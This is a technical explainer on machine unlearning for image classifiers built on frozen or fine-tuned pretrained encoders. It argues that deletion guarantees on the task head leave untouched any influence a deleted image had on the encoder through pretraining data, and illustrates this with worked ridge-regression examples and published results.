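# Pretraining membership and task membership: which data an unlearning guarantee covers

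## What are the two ways an image can be in a model's training data?

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. It may be needed because people want their data deleted or because some training images turn out to be wrong or harmful. Developers often train image models in two rounds, on two datasets, and the rounds may be years apart and done by different people. The first round trains a general-purpose network on a very large collection of images, and the second adapts that network to a particular task using a much smaller collection. Unlearning methods usually act only on the smaller collection, and whether that is enough for a given image depends on whether the image was also in the larger one.

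A photograph of a healing surgical scar could enter a model's training data in two ways. Someone puts it on a web page, a crawler collects it, and a company trains an image network on it along with several hundred million other pictures. Years later, the patient uploads the same photograph to a clinic's app, which sorts pictures of wounds into "healing normally" and "needs an appointment". The clinic built the app on the company's network, and it adds the photograph to its own training data. If the patient then asks the clinic to delete the photograph, the clinic can erase the file and rebuild its own part of the app. But it cannot remove the photograph from the company's network, and it may not know that the company trained on it.

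The first half of this story has happened. In September 2022 an artist who uses the name Lapine reported finding private photographs of herself, taken after an operation, in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs from the web (*Incident 465* in the AI Incident Database). *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes another case, in which a person wanted their medical records removed from the dataset. One of the dataset's authors replied that the hosting website was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". It is true that they don't host the images, because LAION-5B is a table of web addresses and captions, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them. But deleting a row from the table doesn't affect the copies people already have or the networks they have trained on those copies.

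How common such images are depends on what they show. In *Privacy in Image Datasets*, Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) identified 833 pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M, a smaller collection, or about two images in a million. Some showed names, places, dates or phone numbers. Faces are much more common. CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs, comes with a tool that blurs faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the tool misses at least 100 million images of real faces.

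Researchers also test general-purpose networks on clinical images. *UltraBench 2* (2026) evaluates DINOv3, which Meta pretrained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, on medical ultrasound. Expectant parents post their scans on Instagram, as Lohanimit and colleagues point out, so the same scan could in principle be in both the pretraining data and the ultrasound dataset.

### Building on an encoder

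The network from the first round is an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's features. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2022) uses an encoder that gives 1,024 numbers for each image. It is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The training adjusted the weights so that an image and its own caption got similar lists of numbers, while an image and any other caption got dissimilar ones. OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart, learned from LAION data (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025, *DINOv3*). None of this training uses the labels of a later task, so one encoder can serve many tasks.

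The head is the small model that maps features to those labels. In the simplest case it is linear, which means that for each label it multiplies every feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. The head predicts the label with the highest total. For the clinic's two labels, a linear head on CLIP features would have 2 × 1,024 weights and two constants, or 2,050 parameters. A mid-sized DINOv3 encoder has 307 million.

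P stands for the pretraining data, T for the task data (images with their labels), and φ for the encoder, so φ(x) is the list of features for an image x.

The way to build on φ that takes the least compute is to freeze it. The developer runs every image in T through φ and trains only the head on the resulting features. Researchers call this linear probing when the head is linear. The encoder's weights don't change, so nothing from T gets into them. Siméoni and colleagues designed DINOv3 with this use in mind, and *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), which studies how to detect fake faces held up to a camera, compares a range of frozen encoders with linear heads.

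Fine-tuning starts from φ's weights and updates them, together with the head, while training on T. This produces a new encoder that depends on both datasets. Fine-tuning is often more accurate, but Liu and colleagues found it far slower to retrain. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an intermediate approach that keeps the first K layers of a network fixed and trains the rest.

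A developer can also use φ to search a memory instead of training a head. In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) store φ(x) and the label for every image in T. For a new image, they compute the features, find the closest stored entries (by the angle between the two lists of numbers), and take a weighted vote on the label. The entry at rank i has a vote of 1/(2 + i), so closer entries count for more. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, this got 83.6% of labels right, against 86.3% for a linear head on the same encoder. In exchange for the lower accuracy, a developer can remove a task image by deleting its entry. But Geirhos and colleagues write that unlearning "remains challenging" if the encoder itself was trained on the data in question.

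Deleting an image from a system's memory does not always remove its effect on the system. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two designs. In retrieval-augmented classification, the task images fill a memory and also train an ordinary classifier beside it, so deleting an image's row from the memory leaves its effect on the classifier's weights. Tip-Adapter keeps CLIP frozen and holds the task images only in a cache, so deleting a task image from the cache removes its contribution.

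### Two memberships

An image has pretraining membership if it is in P, and task membership if it is in T. Both are facts about how the model was trained, not measurements of the model, so an image can be in P and leave hardly any trace on φ. Images in both datasets make up the overlap. Near copies count as the same image, such as a rescaled or cropped version of the scar photograph.

Overlap can be deliberate. For DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the developers assembled 142 million pretraining images by combining two existing datasets, one of them ImageNet-22k, with similar-looking web images. For DINOv3, they mixed ImageNet-1k into the Instagram images. Anyone who then fits a head to an ImageNet task is using images that already helped train φ.

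The names for this distinction come from Laguna and colleagues, whose system uses a frozen encoder to search a memory. In one experiment, they pretrained the encoder on ImageNet and ran the system on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset, so the images to be forgotten were already in P at another resolution. In an appendix, they call pretraining membership "out of scope" and say they target "task-specific membership", shortened here to task membership. They justify this by assuming that an outsider can only query the finished model and see its outputs. To avoid the overlap, they suggest training the encoder on separate data that nobody will ask to have forgotten.

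Liu and colleagues had made much the same distinction without naming it. They assumed the encoder was pretrained on public data that raised no privacy concerns, and left the privacy of encoders outside their scope. Lapine's photographs are a fair reason to question that assumption, since "public" may mean only that a crawler could reach the picture.

The scar photograph could be in any of four situations. The table shows what changes in each when the clinic deletes its record and refits the head on a frozen φ.

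| | In the task data T | Not in the task data T |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data P | Both: the photograph no longer affects the head directly, but φ remains as the photograph helped to shape it | Only pretraining: the clinic has no record to delete, and φ stays the same |
| Not in the pretraining data P | Only task: the photograph's influence on the model is gone | Neither: there is nothing to delete and no influence to remove |

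In both left-hand cells, the clinic does the same work and can send the patient the same letter. The two outcomes differ only because of what P contains, and companies often do not disclose what they trained on. The upper right-hand cell covers people who may never have heard of the clinic but whose pictures were used to train the encoder in its app.

If the clinic fine-tuned φ, refitting the head does not fully remove a photograph's influence, even if the photograph was only in T, because it also affected the fine-tuned weights. The clinic would have to go back to the original φ and repeat the fine-tuning without the photograph.

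### What unlearning aims at, and how researchers test it

Unlearning researchers divide T into a forget set, the examples to be removed, and a retain set, the examples that stay. One dataset in Laguna and colleagues' experiments has 7,007 training images of skin lesions, so a request to remove 10% of them gives a forget set of about 700 images and a retain set of about 6,300.

An unlearned model should match the retrained reference, which is a model trained again without the forget set. One such reference still labelled about 75% of the forgotten lesions correctly because it had learned from similar lesions in the retain set. Its accuracy on new lesions was close, at 76%.

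Exact unlearning yields a model with the same distribution as the retrained reference. The definition uses distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data seldom end with the same weights. Retraining is exact by definition, and for the clinic's frozen encoder it could mean refitting 2,050 numbers. Approximate unlearning aims only for a model that behaves like the reference. NegGrad+, for instance, trains the finished model further to raise its error on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. Tests then have to show whether the result is close enough, although some methods have a formal guarantee.

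When a model has two rounds of training, "trained again" can mean two things. Write the pipeline as φ = Pretrain(P), followed by model = Fit(φ, T). Without the photograph x, the reference is either

Fit(Pretrain(P), T without x)

or

Fit(Pretrain(P without x), T without x).

If x was never in P, the two references are the same. If it was, they can differ, and Laguna and colleagues use the upper one for their own system, leaving the encoder as it is. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds a related problem with the standard, which researchers formulated for models trained on one body of data in a single stage. The paper argues that for models trained in several stages, methods that compute their updates from the forget set alone cannot in general reach the reference, because the outcome of unlearning depends on the order of the stages.

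The usual test is a membership inference attack, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether an example was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident on images they trained on. A correct inference can do harm by itself. Zou and colleagues observe that if a model for some disease was trained on patients' records, knowing that a person's record was among them reveals that the person has the disease.

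Researchers commonly score an attack by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly drawn member a higher score than a randomly drawn non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Zou and colleagues reached 0.906 against a network trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. After successful unlearning, an attack that tries to distinguish the forget set from images that were never in T should have an AUC near 0.5.

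A score of this kind means little unless we specify which dataset the members belong to. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) sorts images into three classes (forget, retain and unseen) by their place in the training data of a single model. If we applied these classes to a model built on φ and treated T as the training data, "unseen" would include images that were in P.

Privacy research on transfer learning, the reuse of a pretrained network, had separated the two datasets years earlier. Zou and colleagues give the teacher model and the student model separate datasets and distinguish three attacks: querying the teacher about the teacher's data, querying the student about the student's data, and querying the student about the teacher's data. They leave out querying the teacher about the student's data because the teacher never trained on it. Abascal, Wu and colleagues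 (2023), in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data*, define the third attack as a formal game. A challenger picks an image either from P or from the same source but outside P, and an adversary who can query only the finished model has to say which.

Abascal and colleagues also describe a case very similar to the clinic's. Company A owns a pretrained model whose training data include a person's sensitive record. Company B fine-tunes that model on data containing the same record, using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one example can change the result. They warn that Company B's privacy guarantee may not hold for that person.

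## What does an unlearning guarantee promise when the encoder is fixed?

An unlearning guarantee compares the models an unlearning method may produce with those that retraining without the deleted example may produce. When the encoder is fixed, retraining changes only the head, so the guarantee applies only to the head.

### Exact unlearning and certified removal

Let A be a learning algorithm and D its training data. The unlearning method M receives D, the example x to be removed, and the trained model A(D). *Making AI Forget You* (2019) defines exact unlearning by the condition that

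M(D, x, A(D)) has the same distribution as A(D without x).

A weaker standard is (ε, δ)-certified removal, which Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, take over from earlier work by Guo and colleagues. It requires two inequalities to hold for every set O of possible models:

Pr[M(D, x, A(D)) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without x) in O] + δ

Pr[A(D without x) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D, x, A(D)) in O] + δ

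O could be the set of all models that are more than 90% confident about the scar photograph. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is one in 100,000, and retraining without the photograph gives a model in O 20% of the time. Then unlearning gives a model in O between about 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Someone who finds that a model is in O learns very little about whether the clinic unlearned the photograph or never had it. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

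*Making AI Forget You* adds that whoever chooses x must do so independently of the trained model. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows what can happen otherwise, using a "model" that is only the sum of its records. The records are either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, so the sum is −1 or 1. Suppose everyone with a negative record withdraws if the published sum is negative, and everyone with a positive record withdraws if it is positive. The new sum is then 2 if the disputed record was −1, and −2 if it was 1. An observer who knows how people react can recover the deleted record from the new sum alone, even though the method matched retraining perfectly. Something similar could happen at the clinic if patients learned that the app misreads one kind of scar and everyone with that kind withdrew.

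These definitions use a single dataset, though the terminology can make this easy to miss. In *The Unseen Threat* (2026), the "pre-trained model" is the model before unlearning, trained on the same data that contains the forget set. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits its model into a feature extractor and a classifier but trains both on D, so producing its retrained reference means refitting both. A developer who freezes φ and refits only the head is comparing against a different reference model.

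### Two targets for a model built in two stages

With φ = Pretrain(P) fixed and w = Fit(φ, T) as the head, the guarantee is that, for every set O of possible heads,

Pr[M(φ, T, x, w) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Fit(φ, T without x) in O] + δ,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. The same φ appears on both sides. If x helped to shape φ, it did so on both sides equally, and the comparison can't register it.

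For full deletion, the encoder and the unlearned head together would have to be close in distribution to a pair trained without x. With φ′ = Pretrain(P without x), that pair is

φ′ and Fit(φ′, T without x).

This target coincides with the fixed-encoder one if x was never in P, provided that the developer also made no use of T in choosing or adjusting φ. (Running the pretraining again would probably give different weights, but from the same distribution.)

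If x was in P, a user might not notice the difference between the targets. Suppose that leaving x out of P only applied the same rotation about the origin to every feature vector. A linear head trained with the usual penalty on squared weights would rotate with them and make exactly the same predictions as before.

Agreement between predictions is therefore weak evidence that two encoders are the same, as *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) shows with a linear head. Let d be the difference between the features that two encoders give an image. A head with weights w gives the same prediction for both if w · d = 0. One training step on an example with features f adds a multiple of f to w, so the predictions still agree only if f · d = 0 as well. After steps on enough varied examples, they can keep agreeing only if d = 0. A clinic that unlearns a photograph and later refits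 the head for a new purpose could therefore expose a difference in φ that its earlier tests missed.

Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) raise the same problem in a footnote to *Descent-to-Delete*. They write that deleting a record from a database should keep it out of future models, but perhaps not if those models use earlier models, trained before the deletion, as inputs. A fixed encoder trained before the deletion is one such input.

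### Deleting an example from a ridge head

For one common kind of head, a developer can reach the fixed-encoder target exactly and with little work. Ridge regression fits a linear head by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Let f_i = φ(x_i) be the features of image i, and y_i its label, written as a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The head W minimises

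Σ ‖y_i − Wᵀf_i‖² + γ‖W‖², with γ > 0.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(S + γI) W = G, where S = Σ f_i f_iᵀ and G = Σ f_i y_iᵀ.

S adds up, over all the images, the product of every pair of features. G does the same for every feature and label. Because γ is positive, the equation has exactly one solution, and the images affect it only through these two sums. To delete an image with features f and label y, the developer computes

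S_new = S − f fᵀ and G_new = G − f yᵀ,

and solves the equation again. The new sums are the ones that retraining on the remaining images would compute, so the head is the same too. Chance plays no part in the fit, so having "the same distribution" here means having the same numbers.

*Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (Quan, Wu and Montana, 2026) turns this into a protocol for data spread over many owners. In a hospital network, for example, each hospital could keep its images and send only its contributions to S and G to a central server. For 768 features and ten classes, S has 589,824 entries and G has 7,680, however many images there are. Sending only the sum of the feature vectors in place of S would take less space, but the server couldn't compute the head from it. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as (1, 1) and (0, 0), but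 the two pairs give different versions of S and so, in general, different heads.

The protocol requires every participant to use the same frozen encoder and preprocessing, and the encoder must give the same features each time it processes the same image. If the encoder has randomness that the developer cannot switch off, the participant must save an image's features when adding it and subtract those saved features later. Each request must also be for an image that is still in the sums.

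Quan and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets, using DINOv2 as the encoder, and on one set of tweets, using a language model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the resulting heads labelled 98.0% of test images correctly, the same as ridge regression on the pooled data. On a set of handwritten characters, the weights differed from those of pooled retraining by about one part in a billion when the server used 64-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit arithmetic, the difference reached half a percent for the version that solves the equation from scratch each time. The weights are algebraically equal, so how closely a real system matches pooled retraining depends on the computer's rounding.

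In all of these tests, the pooled retraining used the same frozen encoder, so a match to one part in a billion is strong evidence about the head but no evidence about what DINOv2 learned from its own training images. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that if people can withdraw data used to train the encoder, removing that data's influence from the head is not enough.

### A worked example with one feature

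Suppose an encoder gives one number per image and the task is to predict one number. Three images have features 1, 2 and 2 and labels 1, 1 and 3, and the penalty γ is 1. Then S is the sum of the squared features, G is the sum of each feature times its label, and the head is a single weight, G / (S + 1).

| | S | G | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three images | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
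| Third image subtracted | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Retrained on the first two images, same encoder | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Retrained on the first two images, encoder that never saw the third | 1.44 + 3.61 = 5.05 | 1.2 + 1.9 = 3.1 | 3.1/6.05 ≈ 0.512 |

The last row uses invented values, 1.2 and 1.9, for the features that an encoder pretrained without the third image would give the other two images. In a real system, nobody would know these values without repeating the pretraining.

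The weights 0.5 and 0.512 are close, but the two models' predictions are further apart. For the first image, the unlearned model predicts 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the model on the other encoder predicts 0.512 × 1.2, or about 0.61. Most of that gap comes from the feature, which no change to the head can correct.

The example also shows why the encoder must stay the same. Suppose the company updates φ after the clinic builds its head, and the new version gives the third image a feature of 1.8 (also invented). If the clinic recomputes the feature and subtracts its contribution from the old sums, it gets S = 5.76, G = 3.6 and a weight of about 0.533, which matches neither target.

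### When subtraction is not enough

Developers often fit classifiers with logistic regression, which models the probability of each label. Deleted data can't be removed from such a model by subtracting its contribution from a short list of sums. According to Marchant and colleagues, Guo and colleagues' method for linear models of this kind moves the weights towards the new minimum of the training error with a Newton step, which estimates where that minimum lies from the error's slope and curvature at the current weights.

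Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* that the estimate is exact for squared error. In the example above, the error on the two remaining images plus the penalty is 6w² − 6w + 2. At w = 0.9 the slope is 4.8 and the curvature is 12, so the step goes to 0.9 − 4.8/12 = 0.5. With logistic regression the curvature changes as w changes, so the step slightly misses the minimum. The size and direction of that miss could reveal something about the deleted example.

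Guo and colleagues hide the miss with noise. During the original training, they add a random linear term to the training error, which shifts the minimum by an amount that an outsider cannot predict. With each deletion, the method updates an upper bound on the slope left over at the new weights. The noise can mask a leftover slope of up to

σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))),

where σ is the noise's standard deviation. Once the bound passes this value, the developer has to retrain. More noise allows more deletions before that point but gives a less accurate model. Marchant and colleagues report that Guo and colleagues' update was about a thousand times faster than retraining, and that in some cases the method handled up to 10,000 of them first. They also show that a hostile user can submit training data designed to use up the allowance when deleted. The attack costs the developer computing time, but the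 guarantee survives because the developer does retrain.

### Extending the guarantee to the encoder

If a linear head sits on a deep network, its certificate covers the whole model in two situations. In one, x was not in P, which researchers usually assume by treating P as public data that nobody will ask to have deleted. In the other, x may have been in P, but the provider trained the encoder with differential privacy. This means that for every set E of possible encoders,

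Pr[Pretrain(P) in E] ≤ e^ε₁ · Pr[Pretrain(P without x) in E] + δ₁,

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged.

A composition theorem combines the two guarantees. Suppose pretraining is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private, and the head's unlearning method gives (ε₂, δ₂)-certified removal for every encoder φ. Then the encoder and the unlearned head together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-certified removal, with full deletion as the target.

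The parameters add because we can get from the real model to the target in two steps. The first step replaces the unlearned head with a refitted one while keeping φ fixed, and the second replaces φ with φ′. The first can multiply a probability by at most e^ε₂ and the second by at most e^ε₁, so together they can multiply it by at most e^ε₂ × e^ε₁ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The δ terms need more care, since multiplying out the two inequalities would enlarge one of them. For a given φ, let q(φ) be the chance that the refitted head, together with φ, falls in some set of outcomes. The head's guarantee limits the same chance for the unlearned head to

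min(1, e^ε₂ · q(φ)) + δ₂.

The bound still holds with the "min" because no probability exceeds 1. The "min" keeps that term between 0 and 1, and differential privacy ensures that the average of any such quantity grows by at most a factor of e^ε₁, plus δ₁, when φ′ replaces φ. Adding δ₂ gives the stated total, and the same argument works in the other direction.

For an exact ridge head, ε₂ and δ₂ are zero (rounding aside), so the bound for the whole model is the encoder's own. This bound is useful only if ε₁ is small. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, so if P holds ten copies of the scar photograph, the limit for removing all of them is 10ε₁. With ε₁ = 1, the factor e^10 is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction. If the encoder was trained without differential privacy, there is no ε₁ to use in the theorem, and private fine-tuning on T does not supply one.

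### How the guarantee can fail

Even the narrower promise about the head depends on x having no influence on the model except through the terms that the developer removes.

Fine-tuning φ on T breaks this condition, since x then affects the encoder as well. Subtracting x's own terms from S and G leaves sums that retraining would not produce. Undoing the fine-tuning itself is hard because, as Golatkar and colleagues explain, a small change in the data can lead a deep network to very different final weights. Their solution keeps the original weights fixed and approximates the effect of fine-tuning with a second set of weights, which enter the model linearly:

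output = f(x) + ∇f(x) · u

Here f is the pretrained network, ∇f(x) lists how its output responds to a small change in each weight, and u holds the changes to the weights learned from the users' data. Fitting u is a ridge problem, so a Newton step again gives the right answer, though Golatkar and colleagues have to approximate the step because the network has millions of weights. Setting u to zero removes all the users' data. The pretraining data stays in f, because they assume nobody will need to remove it.

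A subtler failure occurs when the developer doesn't change φ's weights but uses T to choose among encoders. Suppose the clinic tries CLIP and DINOv3 on its wound photographs and keeps the one that makes fewer mistakes. If the deleted photograph decided that choice, retraining without it would have started from the other encoder.

The same goes for settings such as the penalty γ. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) gives an example in which a developer estimates an average and chooses between no penalty and an infinite one by cross-validation, which tests settings on held-out data. With three records, the values are −1/3, −1/3 and 3. Cross-validation selects the infinite penalty because of the outlier, which forces the estimate to 0. Without the outlier, it would select no penalty, and the estimate would be −1/3. An unlearning method that deletes the outlier but keeps the setting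 returns 0, so the result still depends on the deleted record. One photograph among thousands will rarely change such a choice, and with a frozen encoder it is practical for the clinic to repeat the comparison without that photograph. But a proof that treats φ and γ as fixed in advance does not apply if the clinic chose them using x.

Stored data can also undo a deletion. The clinic may still hold x's saved features after deleting the image and correcting the head. Old copies of the sums can reveal the same features. In the worked example, S fell from 9 to 5 and G from 9 to 3. Anyone with both versions can subtract to find that the deleted image had a squared feature of 4 and a feature-label product of 6. If features are never negative, the feature was 2 and the label 3. Recovering the features is even easier with class labels, because the column of G for the image's class changes by exactly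 f.

The clinic can't avoid this by throwing the sums away and keeping only the head. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. This can happen with the one-feature head. Two images with features 5 and 2 and labels 4.2 and 3 also give a weight of 27/30 = 0.9. Deleting the image with feature 2 and label 3 from this dataset leaves a weight of 21/26, or about 0.81, whereas deleting it from the earlier dataset left 0.5. The old weight and the deleted image don't determine the new weight, so the developer has to keep something else.

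The guarantee should also cover what the developer keeps. Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" when the entire saved state is close to what retraining would produce, a stricter standard than requiring this only of the published model. Updated sums meet the stricter standard in exact arithmetic, as long as the developer also deletes the old versions and any saved features of x. Chourasia and Shah prove that a method can meet the weaker standard at every release while its hidden state leaks a little more about a deleted record each time, until an observer who sees enough releases can identify the record. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) pairs exact deletion from the model with history-independent data structures, whose contents in memory depend only on the records they now hold.

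## Why do most unlearning methods leave the pretrained encoder alone?

Most unlearning methods suit users like the clinic, which downloaded its encoder, does not have the images the company trained it on, and receives deletion requests only about its own photographs. These are good reasons for the clinic to leave the encoder as it is. They are weaker reasons for the company, and they are not evidence that a deleted photograph has no influence on the encoder.

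### The practical reasons

To retrain the encoder φ without a particular photograph, deployers need the rest of the pretraining set P, which they rarely have. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) point out in *Position* that Google never released JFT, its collection of 4 billion labelled web images, and that LAION-5B's creators took their dataset down because it indexed child sexual abuse material.

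Unlearning is sometimes possible without the original training data. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses a substitute dataset. In one test, the model was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the substitute was USPS, a different set of digits. But the test networks either have at most two convolutional layers below a linear one or use Golatkar and colleagues' design, where unlearning only has to change a linear set of weights. An encoder trained on a billion images is a much harder case.

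The reason with the clearest numbers is that pretraining an encoder takes far more computing than fitting a head to its features. Siméoni and colleagues report that pretraining the largest DINOv3 network took 61,440 hours on H100 GPUs, or seven years on a single GPU. They estimate that repeating the run would use 47 megawatt-hours of electricity. Rost, Figlia and colleagues (2026) fitted a head to DINOv3 features of 6,559 underwater photographs in about 9 seconds on a laptop (*Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings*). Computing the features took another 13 minutes, but deleting a photograph doesn't change the features of the others, so only the 9-second fit would have to be repeated.

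Meta had distilled their small encoder from the large network, which means it trained the encoder to imitate the large network's output. To remove an Instagram picture from the encoder by retraining, Meta would have to retrain the large network without that picture and then distil the encoder again.

Smaller encoders take far less compute to retrain. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a complete pretraining run on ImageNet-1k takes between 6.5 and 42 hours on eight H100s, depending on the encoder's size and the length of training. A company with an encoder like that could collect deletion requests and retrain every month. The compute required rules out retraining the largest encoders for every request, but it does not justify never retraining any encoder.

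The deployer also doesn't pay for pretraining. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts DINOv3 to recognise British wildlife in camera-trap pictures, a full fine-tuning run took about 91 minutes and 0.39 kilowatt-hours, not counting the pretraining that the encoder's developers had already done.

Many models share one encoder, so replacing it is disruptive. If the company released a retrained φ, its features would no longer match the heads people had fitted to the old one. The clinic would have to recompute its features, refit its head and test the app again, and anyone who kept the old φ would keep the photograph's influence. But sharing also makes that influence matter more, because a single photograph in P can affect every model built on φ. Tramèr and colleagues similarly argue that pretrained models can amplify a leak by carrying personal information into new applications.

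Finally, the requests a deployer receives are about T. Patients know that they gave the clinic a photograph, and they have no reason to write to it about a picture that a crawler found. People do object to pretraining data when they learn about it, as the person whose medical records were in LAION-5B did. Sometimes their objections end the use of a whole dataset. TinyImages, a collection of 80 million web pictures from which researchers drew CIFAR-10, is no longer in use because it contained offensive and derogatory images. Deployers may receive few requests about P only because people don't know their pictures are in it.

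### What each kind of method changes

The simplest approach is to refit the head. Liu and colleagues deleted 50 random training images and refitted a linear head on frozen CLIP features without them, averaging over five random choices. On STL10, a set of 5,000 labelled training photographs, refitting took 59 seconds and the new model labelled 98.4% of test images correctly. Resetting CLIP to its original weights and fine-tuning it again took more than two and a half hours and reached 96.2%. (Fine-tuning was the more accurate option on their other two datasets.)

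They also retrained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch on the remaining images.

| Dataset and number of training images | Refitted head on frozen CLIP | ResNet-18 retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| STL10, 5,000 | 98.4% correct, 59 seconds | 75.4% correct, 1,210 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 95.4% correct, 479 seconds | 94.6% correct, 8,630 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 | 75.1% correct, 941 seconds | 50.6% correct, 18,200 seconds |

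Both columns show exact unlearning, but only the ResNet-18 column covers the whole model. The ResNet-18 had no pretraining, so retraining it removes the deleted images entirely. By a rough comparison of the columns, full deletion lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10, where it also takes over two hours of computing, and by 23 points on STL10. The comparison is rough because CLIP's encoder is also a different and more powerful kind of network. Still, a clinic with a few thousand wound photographs would probably find it hard to give up a pretrained encoder.

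Another approach, *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), splits the task data T into as many as 256 shards and trains a separate adapter for each. An adapter is a small module that works on the output of a frozen encoder, and the system combines the adapters' predictions. An adapter trained on very few images is inaccurate, so adapters in the same group also train on each other's shards. With shards of 100 images in groups of four, deleting an image would then require retraining four adapters on the group's 400 images, instead of one adapter on its own shard. For the same amount of retraining per deletion, sharing shards this way was up to 14% more accurate than dividing the data uniformly.

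Dukler and colleagues achieve exact unlearning of the task data while keeping the encoder frozen. They also suggest that data unlikely to attract deletion requests, such as synthetic or carefully vetted images, can safely be shared with every adapter. The adapters also share the encoder, although the images used to pretrain it may not have been vetted.

### Subtracting what fine-tuning added

If the developer fine-tuned φ, an unlearning method can work on the difference that fine-tuning made. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, call this difference a task vector:

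τ = W_FT − W_init

W_FT is the list of weights after training on T, and W_init is the list of weights at the start. The method estimates the part of τ that comes from the forget set, τ_F, and subtracts a multiple of it:

W_unlearned = W_FT − α τ_F

The method finds τ_F from the inputs that each layer receives when the network processes the forget set. Those inputs vary mainly along a few directions. In each layer, the method chooses τ_F to account for most of τ along those directions, with a penalty for affecting the directions along which the inputs from retained images mainly vary. It doesn't train on any images to do this.

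Tang and colleagues test two starting points, a public pretrained checkpoint (W_PT) and training from scratch (W0). They set W0 to zero in the formula, so τ contains all the trained weights. In both cases, the retrained reference starts from the same point as the original model and trains only on the retain set.

They score each result with a "tug-of-war" measure, which takes the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy and the reference's on the forget set, the retain set and new images, subtracts each gap from 1, and multiplies the results. A score of 1 means that all three accuracies match. These are the scores of the best variant of the method, using a ResNet-50:

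| Classes to forget | From scratch (W0) | From a pretrained checkpoint (W_PT) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of five CIFAR-100 classes, average of three groups | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| Ten classes of dogs and cats in Tiny ImageNet | 0.915 | 0.990 |

The scores in the two columns measure different achievements. Starting from scratch, the reference has never used the forgotten images at all. Starting from W_PT, the formula becomes

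W_unlearned = W_PT + τ − α τ_F,

and the pretrained weights remain in the sum in full. Tang and colleagues describe their checkpoint's features as ImageNet features, and Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. The reference that labels none of the dogs and cats correctly therefore probably started from weights that had already learned from those photographs.

Unmerge would not help the clinic unlearn a single scar photograph, because it removes what a group of images has in common. It had almost no effect when Tang and colleagues tried to use it to unlearn random images.

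### Changing every weight

Other methods, such as NegGrad+, continue training the whole fine-tuned network. Random relabelling trains it on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn changes only the weights that seem to matter most for those images. All of these methods can change the encoder's weights, but that does not necessarily remove the influence of pretraining.

An invented example with a single weight shows why unlearning methods generally don't change the pretrained encoder. Pretraining gives the weight a value of 2.0, and would have given 1.9 without the photograph x. Fine-tuning on T then adds 0.5, or 0.4 if T does not contain x.

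| | After pretraining | Added by fine-tuning | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Retrained reference, same encoder | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Full deletion | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

A method that matches its reference perfectly moves the weight from 2.5 to 2.4. This changes the encoder but leaves the 0.1 from pretraining. If the method reached 2.3 instead, a comparison of weights would count that as an error. In a real network the contributions don't simply add up, but the same problem arises because the method trains on images from T and aims for a reference that starts from the original φ. Nothing in the procedure measures how x affected the encoder during pretraining. If x was only in P, it isn't in the forget set.

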